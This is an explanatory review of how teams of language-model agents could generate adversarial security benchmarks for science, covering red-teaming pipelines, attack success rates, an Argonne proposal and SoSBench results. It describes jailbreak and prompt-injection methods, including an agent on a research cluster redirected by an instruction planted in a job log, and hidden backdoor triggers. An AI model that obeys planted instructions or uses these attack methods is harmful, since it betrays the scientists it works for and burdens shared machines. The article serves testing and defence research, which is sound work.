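# Using teams of language-model agents to generate adversarial security benchmarks for scientific domains

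## What is an adversarial security benchmark, and why might science need its own?

An adversarial security benchmark is a collection of test prompts written to make an AI system do something its developers or owners have forbidden. Each prompt comes with a rule for grading the answer. Researchers run all the prompts on a system and report how often the attacks worked. The systems tested are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. A chatbot answers questions by continuing text in this way.

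Since 2022, researchers have also used language models to write the prompts and grade the answers. In March 2026, a group at Argonne National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory in Illinois, proposed using a team of models to write security tests for fields such as chemistry, biology and infrastructure research. Whether this is worth doing depends on what the general benchmarks miss and how much of that existing science benchmarks already cover.

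### A secret quiz answer

Suppose a school gives its pupils a homework helper built on a language model. The answer to the only question on tomorrow's chemistry quiz is "copper", and the school has told the helper to keep it secret. To test how well the helper keeps the secret, a teacher writes 50 prompts that try to extract it. Some ask outright, some claim to come from the head teacher, and some hide the request in a long story.

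This is red teaming, which Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, describe as a controlled simulation of malicious behaviour, meant to find weaknesses so that developers can fix them. The plain request behind all 50 prompts ("tell me the quiz answer") is the seed goal, the helper is the target model, and each prompt with its grading rule is an item. In an automated pipeline, a model or set of models called the generator writes the items instead of the teacher.

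Her grading rule is that an attack succeeds if the reply contains the word "copper". Whoever or whatever decides this is the judge. If 12 replies contain the word, the attack success rate (ASR) is 12 out of 50, or 24%. Lin and colleagues give the usual formula:

ASR = Σ I(Qᵢ) / |D|

Here D is the set of items, Qᵢ is one attack prompt, and I equals 1 when the target's output complies with the attack and 0 otherwise.

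Nearly all the difficulty in calculating the ASR is in determining I. Suppose five more replies decline to give the answer but suggest that the pupil think about household wiring. A search for "copper" scores those five as failed attacks, but most teachers would count them as successes. With a human judge the ASR becomes 34%, although the helper has not changed. Published studies also judge success differently. Some look for stock refusals such as "I am sorry", while others use a second language model to judge the reply, so ASRs from two papers may not be comparable even when the items are identical.

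So far the helper only talks, but an agent can also act. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model in a loop that edits files, runs commands, observes the results and tries again. If the helper has access to the school's files and email, a pupil can try to redirect it without speaking to it, by planting an instruction in a shared worksheet that the helper later opens. Security researchers call this prompt injection. They reserve "jailbreak" for attempts to get past a model's safety measures and obtain output that those measures should block. The judge's task is simpler in one way with agents, because it can sometimes ignore what the agent wrote and check what it did, such as whether it emailed the quiz answer.

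### Fixed tests and live attacks

The teacher's collection is a fixed benchmark because its 50 items stay the same from week to week, so she can give them to a rival product and compare the two scores. A live attack adapts to each target, as when a determined pupil reads the refusal, changes his story and tries again.

Fixed items become outdated as models and attack styles change, and developers can learn them. Live attacks come closer to what a real adversary does, but every model then faces different prompts, so a gap between two models' ASRs may reflect how much effort the attacker spent on each. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats adaptive attacks as a complement to fixed benchmarks rather than a replacement, which seems sensible.

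Some benchmarks have both fixed and generated parts. *HarmBench* (2024) fixes a list of harmful behaviours and leaves each attack method to generate its own test prompts for them. A trained classifier then computes the attack success rate. *NRT-Bench* (2026) simulates a nuclear control room where a five-role team of language-model operators looks after six safety functions. Adversaries send messages over several turns and get feedback after each one. To compare four operator models, however, the benchmark replays the same attacks against each model. Between 8.7% and 12.1% of attack sessions ended with the plant losing a safety function.

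The simulator determines the outcome in that experiment by ending the run when a safety function fails, so nobody has to interpret a reply. However, the replayed messages can't adapt to the model receiving them, so the percentages probably understate how often a persistent attacker would succeed against any one of the four models.

### One model attacks, another grades

The two-role scheme goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). One language model generated questions, the target chatbot replied, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies. Until then, people had mostly written such tests by hand, which was slow and expensive.

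Its simplest version needed almost no human writing. The researchers gave the generator the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and sampled half a million questions from it. The chatbot, built on a model with 280 billion parameters, gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%). In a comparison sample, only about 2.3% of the generated questions were themselves offensive, against 36% of the questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. The generator found failures that people looking for them tended to miss, and people presumably found some that it missed.

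Perez and colleagues then trained the generator with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the reply was offensive. The share of offensive replies rose tenfold, to more than 40%, but the test became much narrower. 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the generator kept producing variants of one question that worked (what would you do if you were invisible?). Anyone who builds a benchmark by keeping whatever succeeds runs into the same problem.

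The experiment used the same model, Gopher, as both generator and target, with different instructions for each role. The classifier was a smaller Gopher with extra training, so all three may share blind spots. The researchers acknowledged that biases in the generator limit the variety of tests and that a flawed classifier can miss whole types of failure. They offered the method as a supplement to manual testing and did not promise that it would find everything.

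### What the Argonne group means by security

*Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick, 2026) applies this idea to science, starting by defining three terms. Reliability means factual accuracy and reproducibility. Safety means preventing unintentional physical or biological harm, such as an explosion caused by wrong reaction parameters. Security means protection against malicious or adversarial misuse of scientific knowledge. The same dangerous answer is a safety failure if an honest chemist receives it by accident and a security failure if a poisoner manipulates the model into giving it.

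They then list eight threats, four that arise while a model is in use and four that they place in training.

| Threat | Stage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific narrative manipulation | Use | A model describes a chemical compound that does not exist |
| Data confidentiality breach | Use | A model reveals patient details from clinical trial notes |
| Ethical compliance evasion | Use | A jailbroken model recommends procedures that break biosafety rules |
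| Computational resource disruption | Use | A malformed input file triggers a calculation that ties up a shared supercomputer |
| Experimental data corruption | Training | Altered weather records skew a model's climate projections |
| Embedded scientific bias | Training | A hidden trigger makes a drug-discovery model favour one company's molecules |
| Literature retrieval distortion | Training | A planted database entry leads an assistant to cite invented findings |
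| Research pipeline manipulation | Training | A tampered model file runs hostile code on a research cluster |

The list is useful, but some entries do not quite fit the definitions. A model can invent a compound without any attacker, so that entry is an ordinary factual error, which falls under reliability as the paper defines it. Literature retrieval distortion also seems misplaced under training, since a model that looks things up consults the corrupted database during use.

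That second quibble matters for anyone writing benchmark items. Retrieval distortion fits the format of a prompt plus a grading rule, because a tester can plant a document among the search results and see whether the model repeats it. A hidden trigger fits badly, because an item reveals it only if the tester knows or guesses the trigger. A tampered model file may not be testable with a prompt at all. Ethical compliance evasion fits best of the eight, and benchmark builders have given it the most attention.

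### Three complaints about general benchmarks

Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that general-purpose benchmarks serve science poorly for three reasons. First, well-known benchmarks cover the wrong subjects. TruthfulQA and FEVER check everyday facts and BBQ checks for social stereotypes, whereas the concern in a laboratory is unsafe protocols. Second, JailbreakBench and AdvBench, two standard collections of harmful requests, use generic attack patterns and omit attacks specific to automated research. Third, developers overfit models to famous tests, improving the scores without a matching improvement on the risk those tests are meant to measure.

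The claim about overfitting is plausible, but the paper offers little support for it. The only study it cites for the claim is about how further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour, even unintentionally, not about overfitting. Better evidence on overfitting exists elsewhere and belongs in the discussion of how to keep benchmark items fresh.

The Argonne paper's criticism of existing benchmarks' subject matter is accurate for the benchmarks it names, but much less so for the field as a whole. *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), published ten months earlier, has 3,000 prompts across six sciences, built around hazards that appear in real regulations. The Argonne paper does not cite it or two older science collections, WMDP and SciSafeEval. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), published a month before the Argonne paper, has a science section covering biology, chemistry, physics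 and geography. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026, added 2,400 hazardous questions in 12 disciplines, plus 600 harmless ones to identify models that refuse too much.

Researchers therefore now test models on hazardous questions in chemistry and biology, and the remaining complaints are about the quality and coverage of those tests. Li and colleagues fault earlier science benchmarks for relying on templates and testing recall more than realistic misuse. Their own 12 disciplines leave out infrastructure research, which is one of the Argonne group's three demonstration fields. *NRT-Bench* covers one kind of infrastructure, but its control-room setting is quite different from a research group studying how a power grid fails.

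### Which threats still lack tests

The complaint about missing threats is better supported. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) checked six public attack benchmarks against a grid of 24 cells, which pairs four attacker aims with six kinds of technique. At least 18 cells had no standardised test. One aim, disrupting the service, had no standardised tests at all, even though published attacks of that kind had inflated a model's output up to 46 times. The audit did not include science benchmarks, and private test suites may cover more, so it gives a lower bound on the gap in general public testing.

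Within science, researchers have begun to cover several rows of the Argonne table. *SciTrace* (2026) uses SciSafetyBench, an existing collection of 240 risky research tasks and 120 tasks involving scientific tools. Some of these tasks are harmful only over several steps. The Argonne paper reports that no dedicated benchmark exists for extracting protected health information. *MedPriv-Bench* (2026), from the same month, measures how much of that information nine models leak when answering medical questions. It covers only single exchanges in English and does not include unpublished results or proprietary formulas.

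The Argonne group found no established biomedical benchmark for poisoned literature. Six months earlier, *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) had reported the basic experiment, which gave models helpful, harmful and deliberately doctored documents alongside health questions. The Argonne claim therefore holds only if "established" is read strictly.

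Exhaustion of shared computing resources is the clearest gap left, and it is becoming a practical worry. Zheng and colleagues logged activity on a Harvard research cluster for most of July 2026 and found that people running coding agents made up 19.5% of users but submitted 55.8% of jobs and used 42.7% of the graphics-processor hours. A supercomputer has fixed capacity, and its users queue for it. Even without an attacker, one agent searching a large directory tree can slow the file system for everyone. About 77% of the agent users also fetched outside material such as code packages, which could carry hostile instructions.

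Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, explains why ordinary access controls would not catch an agent that follows a planted instruction. A scientist might ask an agent to find out why a job failed, and the job's log might contain an instruction, planted by someone else, to submit a stream of unrelated jobs. If the agent follows it, the machine's records show only legitimate commands, because the scientist's account has permission to submit jobs. The agent has departed from the task the scientist set, but the system has no record of that task. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that existing checks on agents examine a job before submission, and that nothing monitors it after the scheduler accepts it.

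Current agent benchmarks do not cover this case. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that most security tests are confined to sandboxes with a restricted set of tools. AgentDojo, the best known of them, has 629 security cases set in email, banking, travel and office work. Li is developing TaskBound, a benchmark for supercomputers, but had reported no results from it by July 2026.

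Two other projects come close. *PeakBench* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 workflows to test whether agents overload a machine of limited capacity by launching too many tools at once, but it has no attacker. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) includes one. In one of its tests, an oversized tool output made an agent without the proposed defence use about 720,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process and customers pay for), compared with 186,000 with the defence. However, its agents are general-purpose, and the attack raises the model bill rather than delaying colleagues in a queue. As of late 2026, no public benchmark appears to combine an attacker, an agent and a shared scientific machine.

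The training-stage rows also contain little. As of March 2026, Chaturvedi and colleagues knew of no standard test that connects an attack on computing infrastructure to a wrong scientific result.

The proposed remedy does not fit this argument well. Its published demonstration consists of jailbreak-style prompts in chemistry, biology and infrastructure, tried on GPT-3.5, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of them well behind the current models. Argonne National Laboratory's *Making LLMs Safer for Scientific Applications* describes the full generator as a prototype still in development. Science already has more tests for jailbreaks than for any other threat. Writing more prompts, even good ones, would not be enough to test for resource exhaustion, which requires a simulated cluster with a queue and quotas, a task with stated limits, and a check on what the agent did there.

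## How could a team of agents write such a benchmark?

Chaturvedi and colleagues propose a generator with five kinds of agent, each a language model with its own instructions. An orchestrator receives an order and assigns the work. A domain agent writes scientific scenarios, an adversary agent turns them into attack prompts, a refiner scores the prompts, and a quality-control agent tests them on real models. The group separates the roles because it expects a single model acting as expert, attacker and judge to have conflicting objectives.

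Other teams have already built similar pipelines for general safety testing. A pipeline with an orchestrator and three worker agents produced *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer. *SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) ran seven agents in sequence and produced a benchmark of 23,446 prompts in four days. These pipelines help show what a working version would need, because their builders had to settle many details that the Argonne paper does not specify.

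### From a goal to a set of drafts

A run starts with a goal, which Chaturvedi and colleagues write as:

G = (Domain, Attack Category, k)

The domain is a scientific field, the attack category is the type of attack, and k is the number of examples the user wants. The orchestrator picks a domain agent that specialises in the field, and that agent writes k concepts, each a scientifically plausible scenario or weakness. The paper's example, from infrastructure research, is about exploiting public uncertainty over where an evacuation zone ends.

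That is vaguer than a seed goal because it identifies a weakness but not the output the attacker wants from the model, so a judge would have nothing definite to compare a reply with. A person or an agent has to write down the plain harmful request before grading starts, and the design does not assign that job to anyone.

The domain agent also largely decides what the benchmark covers, which is risky to leave to a model. Zhu and colleagues first asked language models to list every dimension of safety and then divide each into subcategories, but the lists changed between attempts and left gaps. The researchers instead merged the category lists of existing benchmarks, which produced 7 dimensions, 51 categories and 265 subcategories. Current models may be more consistent than the 2025 models they used, and the Argonne agent's task would also be narrower, because the goal already fixes the field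 and the type of attack. Even so, it would be safer to give the agent a written list of hazards and ask for a set number of concepts under each.

The orchestrator then chooses an adversary agent for its expertise in the attack category, and this agent writes a pool of draft prompts from the concepts. Whoever builds the system decides the number of drafts per concept.

A model with good safety training may refuse to write attacks, so Zhu and colleagues used an "uncensored" model, one that rarely refuses, to write harmful text for categories with too few examples. A model of its size, only 24 billion parameters, may be good enough for writing insults, but writing a security test for chemistry requires some knowledge of chemistry, and the most knowledgeable models are also the most likely to refuse.

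### The refiner's rule

The refiner gives every draft three scores, for clarity, effectiveness and subtlety. Chaturvedi and colleagues do not define them further. Presumably a clear draft is one whose request the target can understand, an effective draft is likely to get a harmful answer, and a subtle draft is hard to recognise as an attack. A draft passes if:

min(clarity, effectiveness, subtlety) ≥ τ_R

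Here τ_R is a threshold that the builder chooses, and "min" means the lowest of the three scores, so a draft fails if any one score is too low. That seems right for attack prompts, since a prompt tests nothing if nobody can understand it or if any filter would catch it. A rule based on the average would let a very clear draft make up for having no subtlety.

The effectiveness score is the refiner's guess from reading the draft, which nobody has yet sent to a target. The quality-control agent measures the real success rate later. If accurate, the guess could still save money by removing hopeless drafts before the expensive stage. A prototype could easily test its accuracy by comparing the refiner's scores with the measured rates.

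None of the three scores in the paper's formula measures scientific plausibility, although Argonne National Laboratory's own account of the project says the refiner reviews prompts for it. A draft built on impossible chemistry could therefore get full marks.

The formula also doesn't cover the grading rule. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that reach agents through their add-on skills, shows one way to include it. Two judge models, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5.1, score every case on how well the attack is hidden, whether the case is in the right category, and whether the automatic check looks for a signal that matches the attack. The first score is similar to Argonne's subtlety score. The third has no Argonne counterpart, although a benchmark item needs a rule for grading the answer. As described, Argonne's five agents produce prompts, and someone else would have to turn them into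 items.

### What happens to a failed draft

When a draft fails, the refiner returns it with structured feedback to the adversary agent that wrote it. That agent rewrites the draft, and the refiner scores it again.

The weakness of this loop is that the easiest way to make a harmful request look innocent is to remove the harm. Suppose a draft asks for help hiding bad measurements, and the refiner objects that it is too blatant. After two or three rewrites, the draft may ask only for help laying out a table. It would get an excellent subtlety score, but a model that answered it would have done nothing wrong.

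*ActBench* (2026), which tests office-style agents, avoids much of this by limiting what a revision can change. Its attack model may edit only one assigned part of a case, while the user's instruction, the grading criteria and the attack's target behaviour stay fixed. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models will help researchers violate research-integrity norms, uses a less strict safeguard. Its generator writes the same scenario in four versions, from most overt to most covert, and adds a note explaining how it preserved the violation and the level of intent. Fixing parts of the case is the better safeguard, because a model that has let the request drift can still write a note saying that the request is unchanged.

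The loop also needs a limit. In the laboratory's account, it repeats until the benchmark accepts the prompt, so it could run forever if the concept is poor. *ActBench* keeps a limited number of candidates after each round and makes a set number of edits to each, so the builder knows in advance the most work a round can require.

### The quality-control agent's three checks

Drafts that satisfy the refiner go to the quality-control agent, which first removes near-duplicates. To do this, an embedding model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The agent then calculates the cosine similarity of two lists a and b:

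cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom line divides by their lengths so that only direction counts. Real lists have hundreds of entries or more, but a pair as short as (4, 3) and (5, 0) works the same way. The top is 4 × 5 + 3 × 0 = 20 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, which gives 0.8. Identical directions give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

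Whether a similarity of 0.8 makes two prompts duplicates depends on the cut-off. In *SafetyFlow*, the deduplication agent usually chose 0.9, which left too many near-copies, so the researchers overrode it with 0.75. The pair above would count as duplicates only under the lower cut-off. When Zhu and colleagues filtered four existing safety benchmarks for similar prompts, around 30% of the samples were redundant, and 40% in the worst case.

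They chose the 0.75 cut-off for a huge pool of general harmful text, though, and it may not suit a science benchmark. Prompts about a single laboratory technique share most of their vocabulary, so an embedding model may rate them as similar even when they ask for different things. Somebody would have to read pairs on either side of the cut-off and adjust the figure by hand.

The other two checks decide whether a draft is strong enough. The quality-control agent sends it to a set of development models, which are the models that a pipeline attacks during construction to decide which drafts to keep. It also runs the draft past established safety filters, which are separate programs that screen text for harmful requests. The draft enters the benchmark if:

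ASR(p) ≥ τ_ASR and GPS(p) ≥ τ_GPS

ASR(p) is the attack success rate of a single prompt p, or how often it works across several models. The quiz teacher's ASR instead measured how many of 50 prompts worked on one helper. GPS is the guardrail pass score. The paper does not define it, but it most likely means the share of safety filters that let the prompt through.

Requiring both makes sense, because a prompt that succeeds against a model is of limited interest if every filter in front of the model would have stopped it. But the two numbers may overlap, because companies often put their own filters around commercial models, and an ASR measured on such a model already reflects those filters. The ASR threshold also has a larger effect, because selecting prompts that succeed changes what the finished benchmark's scores mean.

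Prompts that miss either threshold may go to a human reviewer, but people would then see some of the rejected prompts and none of the accepted ones. In the *LPS-Bench* pipeline, experts examine every case. They check that the simulated tools work and that the grading criteria capture the safety violation, and they discard scenarios that are too simple. Cases that fail go back for another round. Reviewing every case looks much better for a science benchmark, because including a scientifically wrong prompt does more damage than losing a good one.

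### One run with invented numbers

The results and thresholds in this example are invented, except for the similarity cut-off of 0.75, which comes from Zhu and colleagues. The example is about research integrity in analytical chemistry, where a successful attack produces a misleading paper but nothing physically dangerous.

The goal is (analytical chemistry, ethical compliance evasion, 20). The domain agent writes 20 concepts, and the adversary agent writes five drafts for each. The refiner scores drafts from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 7, and allows one revision. The quality-control agent tests drafts on four development models, with five attempts on each, and on five safety filters. A draft needs an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 50% and a guardrail pass score of at least 60%.

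| Stage | What happens | Prompts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Five drafts for each of 20 concepts | 100 |
| Refiner, first reading | 42 drafts have a score below 7 | 58 |
| Refiner, after revision | 22 of the 42 now pass, and 20 drop out | 80 |
| Similarity filter | 24 are too close to another draft | 56 |
| ASR and guardrail thresholds | 32 miss at least one | 24 |
| Human review | The reviewer restores 3 of the 32 | 27 |

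Draft 37 comes from a concept about a researcher who wants to leave failed measurements out of a paper without telling readers. The refiner gives it 9 for clarity, 8 for effectiveness and 4 for subtlety, because it openly names the misconduct. The draft fails because its lowest score is 4, though it would have passed under an averaging rule, since its average is exactly 7. It goes back with a note explaining that the wording is too open. The revised version asks for the same misconduct less openly and passes with scores of 8, 8 and 7.

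Draft 37's closest neighbour among the other drafts has a similarity of 0.68, so it passes the similarity filter. Its attack then works in 5, 4, 2 and 0 of the five attempts on each of the four development models, for a success rate of 55% (11 of 20). The attack also gets past four of the five filters (80%), so the draft goes into the benchmark.

Whether Draft 37 qualifies for the benchmark depends on how the builder counts successes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends several attempts per case and suggests counting a success if any of them works, since a real attacker can keep trying. Under that rule, the attack succeeds against three of the four models, and its ASR rises to 75%. *ActBench* accepts a case only if every run during construction succeeds completely and the agent also finishes its legitimate task. Draft 37 would fail that test on three of the four models.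 Counting any success better reflects the risk from a patient attacker, while requiring success every time produces items that give consistent results. A builder has to choose a rule and publish it, because "ASR of at least 50%" means little otherwise.

Of the 32 prompts that miss a threshold, 18 fail only because their ASR is too low, 6 fail only on the filters, and 8 fail on both. The reviewer restores three because the judge had marked successful attacks as failures. Nobody checks whether the judge also marked failed attacks as successes, which would have let weak prompts into the accepted 24.

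The user asked for 20 examples and got 27. Chaturvedi and colleagues use k for both the number of examples wanted and the number of concepts, and they give no rule for stopping early, or for starting again if too few prompts survive. If the 27 prompts come from only 12 of the 20 concepts, eight forms of misconduct are missing from the benchmark. Neither acceptance rule would detect this, because both apply to each prompt separately.

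*Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) addresses this by selecting samples based on the set as a whole. In its pipeline for models that read both images and text, a selection agent picks samples one at a time, aiming for a set that covers diverse scenarios, draws out obviously harmful replies and spreads out the models' safety scores. The last aim is separability, the share of model pairs that a benchmark can confidently distinguish. A simpler remedy would be to reserve at least one place for each concept and send the adversary agent back to any concept whose place is unfilled.

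### What the paper leaves open

Chaturvedi and colleagues give no values for the three thresholds or the similarity cut-off, though these numbers strongly affect which drafts are kept. In the invented run, raising the ASR threshold from 50% to 60% would remove Draft 37 without any change to the draft itself. It also seems unwise to let the agents find the values themselves. Zhu and colleagues considered this and decided against it because they thought the search would take extra time and introduce risks they could not control. Their pipeline ran without human intervention after people had fixed its important settings.

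The choice of models is also open, both for the five agents and for the development models they attack. *SafetyFlow* used DeepSeek-V3 to run its agents and tried GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-3 as alternatives. It tested its prompts on a random set of models and discarded those that never produced a successful jailbreak. A prompt that gets past a weak model may fail against a strong one, so the same draft could have an ASR of 80% with one set of development models and 10% with another. The ASR would also depend on the safety filters, and "established" filters could mean a free classifier from 2023 or the systems that AI companies use today.

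The paper's most serious omission is that none of its five agents has the task of deciding whether an attack worked, even though it criticizes systems in which one model is both attacker and judge. The quality-control agent might grade the replies itself or use another model. *ActBench* uses separate models to edit the attack, carry out the task and rate the result. Zhu and colleagues graded replies with GuardReasoner, a separate model that labels each one as harmful or harmless.

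A label of that sort would be of little use for Draft 37. A methods paragraph that omits the failed measurements looks like any other methods paragraph. The judge can recognise it as misconduct only if it is told which measurements the researcher took and what the researcher wanted to hide. The same problem arises wherever harm depends on context, as it often does in science. So the missing seed goal and grading rule matter more than the missing thresholds. Anyone can try a few thresholds in an afternoon, but the judge can't grade a reply without a definition of success.

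People could grade the replies for a small benchmark. The invented run sends 56 prompts to four models five times each, which produces 1,120 replies. At two minutes per reply, grading them would take about 37 hours. A laboratory could do this once, and perhaps every few months, but hardly after each round of revisions.

### The state of the project in 2026

The Argonne generator is a concept. The paper's ICLR 2026 abstract says the authors conceptualise a mechanism, and the paper describes nearly every step as something an agent "would" do. It reports no ASR, no count of accepted prompts and no comparison with a benchmark written by hand or by a single model.

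The paper's few demonstration prompts show that someone can write a science-themed attack that works on an older model. They aren't evidence that the five agents can write one, and the acknowledgements thank four domain scientists for contributing to the case studies. The prompts also don't show how often such attacks succeed, because readers can't tell how many others failed.

Chaturvedi presented the work on 2 June 2026 at TPC26, a Baltimore conference on very large AI models. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne at TPC26* lists the session as "The Need for New Safety Measures for LLMs in Scientific Applications". According to a later account from the laboratory, the group is building a prototype of a three-layer defence system alongside the generator, and the successful prompts would also be used there to train a safer model. As of early December 2026, the group does not appear to have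 published results from either prototype.

The paper lists several questions for further research, including whether an adversary agent trained in one field, such as bioinformatics, would work well in another, such as climate modelling. The design chooses adversary agents by type of attack and leaves the science to the domain agent, so it depends on attacking skill carrying over between fields. If that skill doesn't carry over, a builder would need a separate adversary for every combination of field and attack, which would raise the cost of the scheme. Another open question is how human experts should give feedback to the agents, and the authors acknowledge that the human role remains conceptual.

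The group also promises publications with quantitative results. The measurements it names cover only the defence system: how much computing its layers use and how well they stop the listed threats. To show whether the generator works, the group would also have to report how many drafts pass each stage, how often experts agree with the judge, and how many of the accepted prompts a chemist or biologist would consider realistic.

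## What have automated pipelines for scientific domains produced?

Language models have written much of the text in several science benchmarks, although none of these benchmarks came from a five-agent team like Argonne's. In *SoSBench*, the best documented of them, a fixed program produced all 3,000 items by calling a handful of models in turn. Jiang and colleagues published the algorithm along with results for more than 30 models, so readers can see what each step contributed and where people had to intervene.

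### From regulations to first drafts

In the first step, experts read regulations and official standards in six fields (chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology) and picked out terms for hazardous things. For chemistry, they used a US fire-safety standard that rates materials from 0 to 4 and kept only those with the highest rating. For pharmacology, they used official lists of controlled drugs.

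Starting from such lists justifies including every item and avoids the problem *SafetyFlow* had when models invented their own categories. That justification is weaker in medicine and psychology, where the terms come mostly from the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. No regulation forbids an illness or an organ, so any harm in those items has to come from the request around the term.

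The researchers then looked up the chemicals and drugs in PubChem, a public database, and collected their other names, including formulas, trade names and slang. One well-known chemical had 91 listed synonyms. They wanted to test whether a model recognises a hazard by more than its everyday name. This step was only partly automatic, because someone had to delete the catalogue numbers and harmless variants that the database returned.

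The team turned the terms into requests by inserting them into sentence templates. It took some templates from AdvBench and wrote others based on real incidents. The resulting set of prompts was large but repetitive.

### The mutation loop

A loop of models then made the prompts more varied. GPT-4o-mini received an existing prompt, its hazard term and a few harmful requests from a general collection as style examples, and wrote a new prompt. The new prompt had to keep the term and was meant to look innocent to a layperson but harmful to an expert. Three small development models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B) answered it, and Llama Guard 3, a classifier trained to detect harmful text, graded each answer. The prompt's score, s(p), is the number of development models whose answers were graded harmful.

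The program uses these scores to decide what to rewrite next. A term's coverage is the highest score that any of its prompts has reached:

c(t) = max s(p), over all prompts p that contain the term t

A term with a coverage of 3 is finished. In each round the program picks unfinished terms at random, and for each one it picks a prompt to rewrite with this probability:

Pr(p | t) = (s(p) + 1) / Σ (s(p′) + 1)

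The sum runs over all the term's prompts. If a term has three prompts with scores of 0, 1 and 2, their weights are 1, 2 and 3, so their chances of being chosen are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Even the prompt that failed on every model can still be chosen. Once a rewritten version draws harmful answers from all three models, the program removes the term from the pool and moves on to neglected terms.

This rule neatly addresses the problem that Perez and colleagues ran into, where a generator rewarded for success kept repeating one question, because the pipeline stops working on a term after succeeding on it. But the rule balances only the terms, not the kinds of request. When GPT-4.1 sorted the finished items by task, 37.1% were requests for what the paper calls misuse writing, 24.1% for instructions or procedures, and 0.2% for plain facts. The rule also favours requests that small models will answer.

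The team sampled 500 items per field from the resulting pool and inspected them by hand. It also released a 300-item version that ranks models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.990 between the two rankings (1 would mean the same order throughout). The other 2,700 items therefore add little to an overall ranking, but they matter more for comparing fields, since the short version has only 50 items in each.

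### What the models did

Jiang and colleagues report a policy-violation rate, which they calculate the same way as an ASR. The items are harmful requests with no jailbreak added, so the rate measures how often a model helps when asked and is a weaker measure of its resistance to attack. The table gives results for six of the 26 general models.

| Model | Released | Biology | Chemistry | Pharmacology | All six fields |
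|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | May 2025 | 5.6% | 15.8% | 11.2% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 10.8% | 12.2% | 41.8% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | 35.4% | 34.2% | 63.4% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 37.4% | 31.4% | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | March 2025 | 85.6% | 60.0% | 91.6% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 81.4% | 83.4% | 96.4% | 84.9% |

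(The paper's conclusion gives 79.1% for DeepSeek-R1, apparently left over from an earlier version.)

Of the 26 models, 24 did worst in pharmacology. The researchers think developers have trained less on this field because earlier benchmarks covered it less. That is plausible, but the fields also differ in their terms and templates. Controlled medicines also have legitimate uses, so harmful requests about them may be harder for models to distinguish from ordinary ones. Researchers would need items matched across fields to decide between these explanations.

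The comparison between developers is slightly uneven because the judge graded a model's reasoning along with its answer only when the reasoning was visible. This may have raised DeepSeek-R1's rate, but it can't account for most of that rate, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also showed its reasoning and had a rate of 14.1%.

Six models specialised for science did no better than general ones. Their rates ranged from 59.3% for ChemDFM, a chemistry model, to 91.5% for BioMistral, a biomedical one. Jiang and colleagues suggest that extra training on scientific text can weaken a model's safety training, or that developers add too little safety training afterwards. They did not test the same models before specialisation, which would have shown whether specialisation made them less safe. The closest comparison is between a science-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, at 71.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B, a later general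 model of the same size, at 54.5%.

The team also tested attacks on the 300-item version. Three standard jailbreaks raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate from 28% to at least 80%, while o4-mini's stayed between 19% and 30%. When GPT-4.1 attacked o4-mini in a conversation of up to five turns, however, o4-mini's rate rose from 25% to 94.7%. A science benchmark that contained only the three fixed jailbreaks would have missed this vulnerability.

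### How the team checked its judge

An appendix describes the only human check on the scores. The researchers took 1,200 prompt-response pairs from six models, choosing 600 pairs that Llama Guard had classified as safe and 600 it had classified as unsafe. They labelled the pairs themselves without seeing Llama Guard's classifications, and discarded any they were unsure about. The GPT-5 judge used for the final results matched their labels 85.2% of the time, compared with 84.9% for Llama Guard and 63.8% for a search for stock refusal phrases.

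The judge disagreed with people on about one pair in seven, even after the hardest cases were removed. The published margins of about one percentage point cover only sampling error, not the judge's mistakes. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are far enough apart that this matters little, but a gap of three or four points between two models could easily come from the judge's mistakes. The paper doesn't report how often the human labellers agreed with each other.

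### Scores for newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published *SoSBench* results for models released in 2026, so the table above covers models well behind the current best. Two other works give some idea of what has changed since.

*SciHazard* is the larger benchmark. Li and colleagues had several models combine 1,548 regulated substances with stages of misuse and technical obstacles into questions, and used a separate track for fields such as law and economics, where the hazard is a scenario rather than a substance. Three frontier models then voted on the severity of each question, and human experts settled ties and refusals. *SoSBench* leans towards the milder levels on this severity scale. Li and colleagues also tested 31 models and agents, and found that deep research agents, which search and read many sources before answering, had harm scores 32.3% higher on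 average than those of ordinary models.

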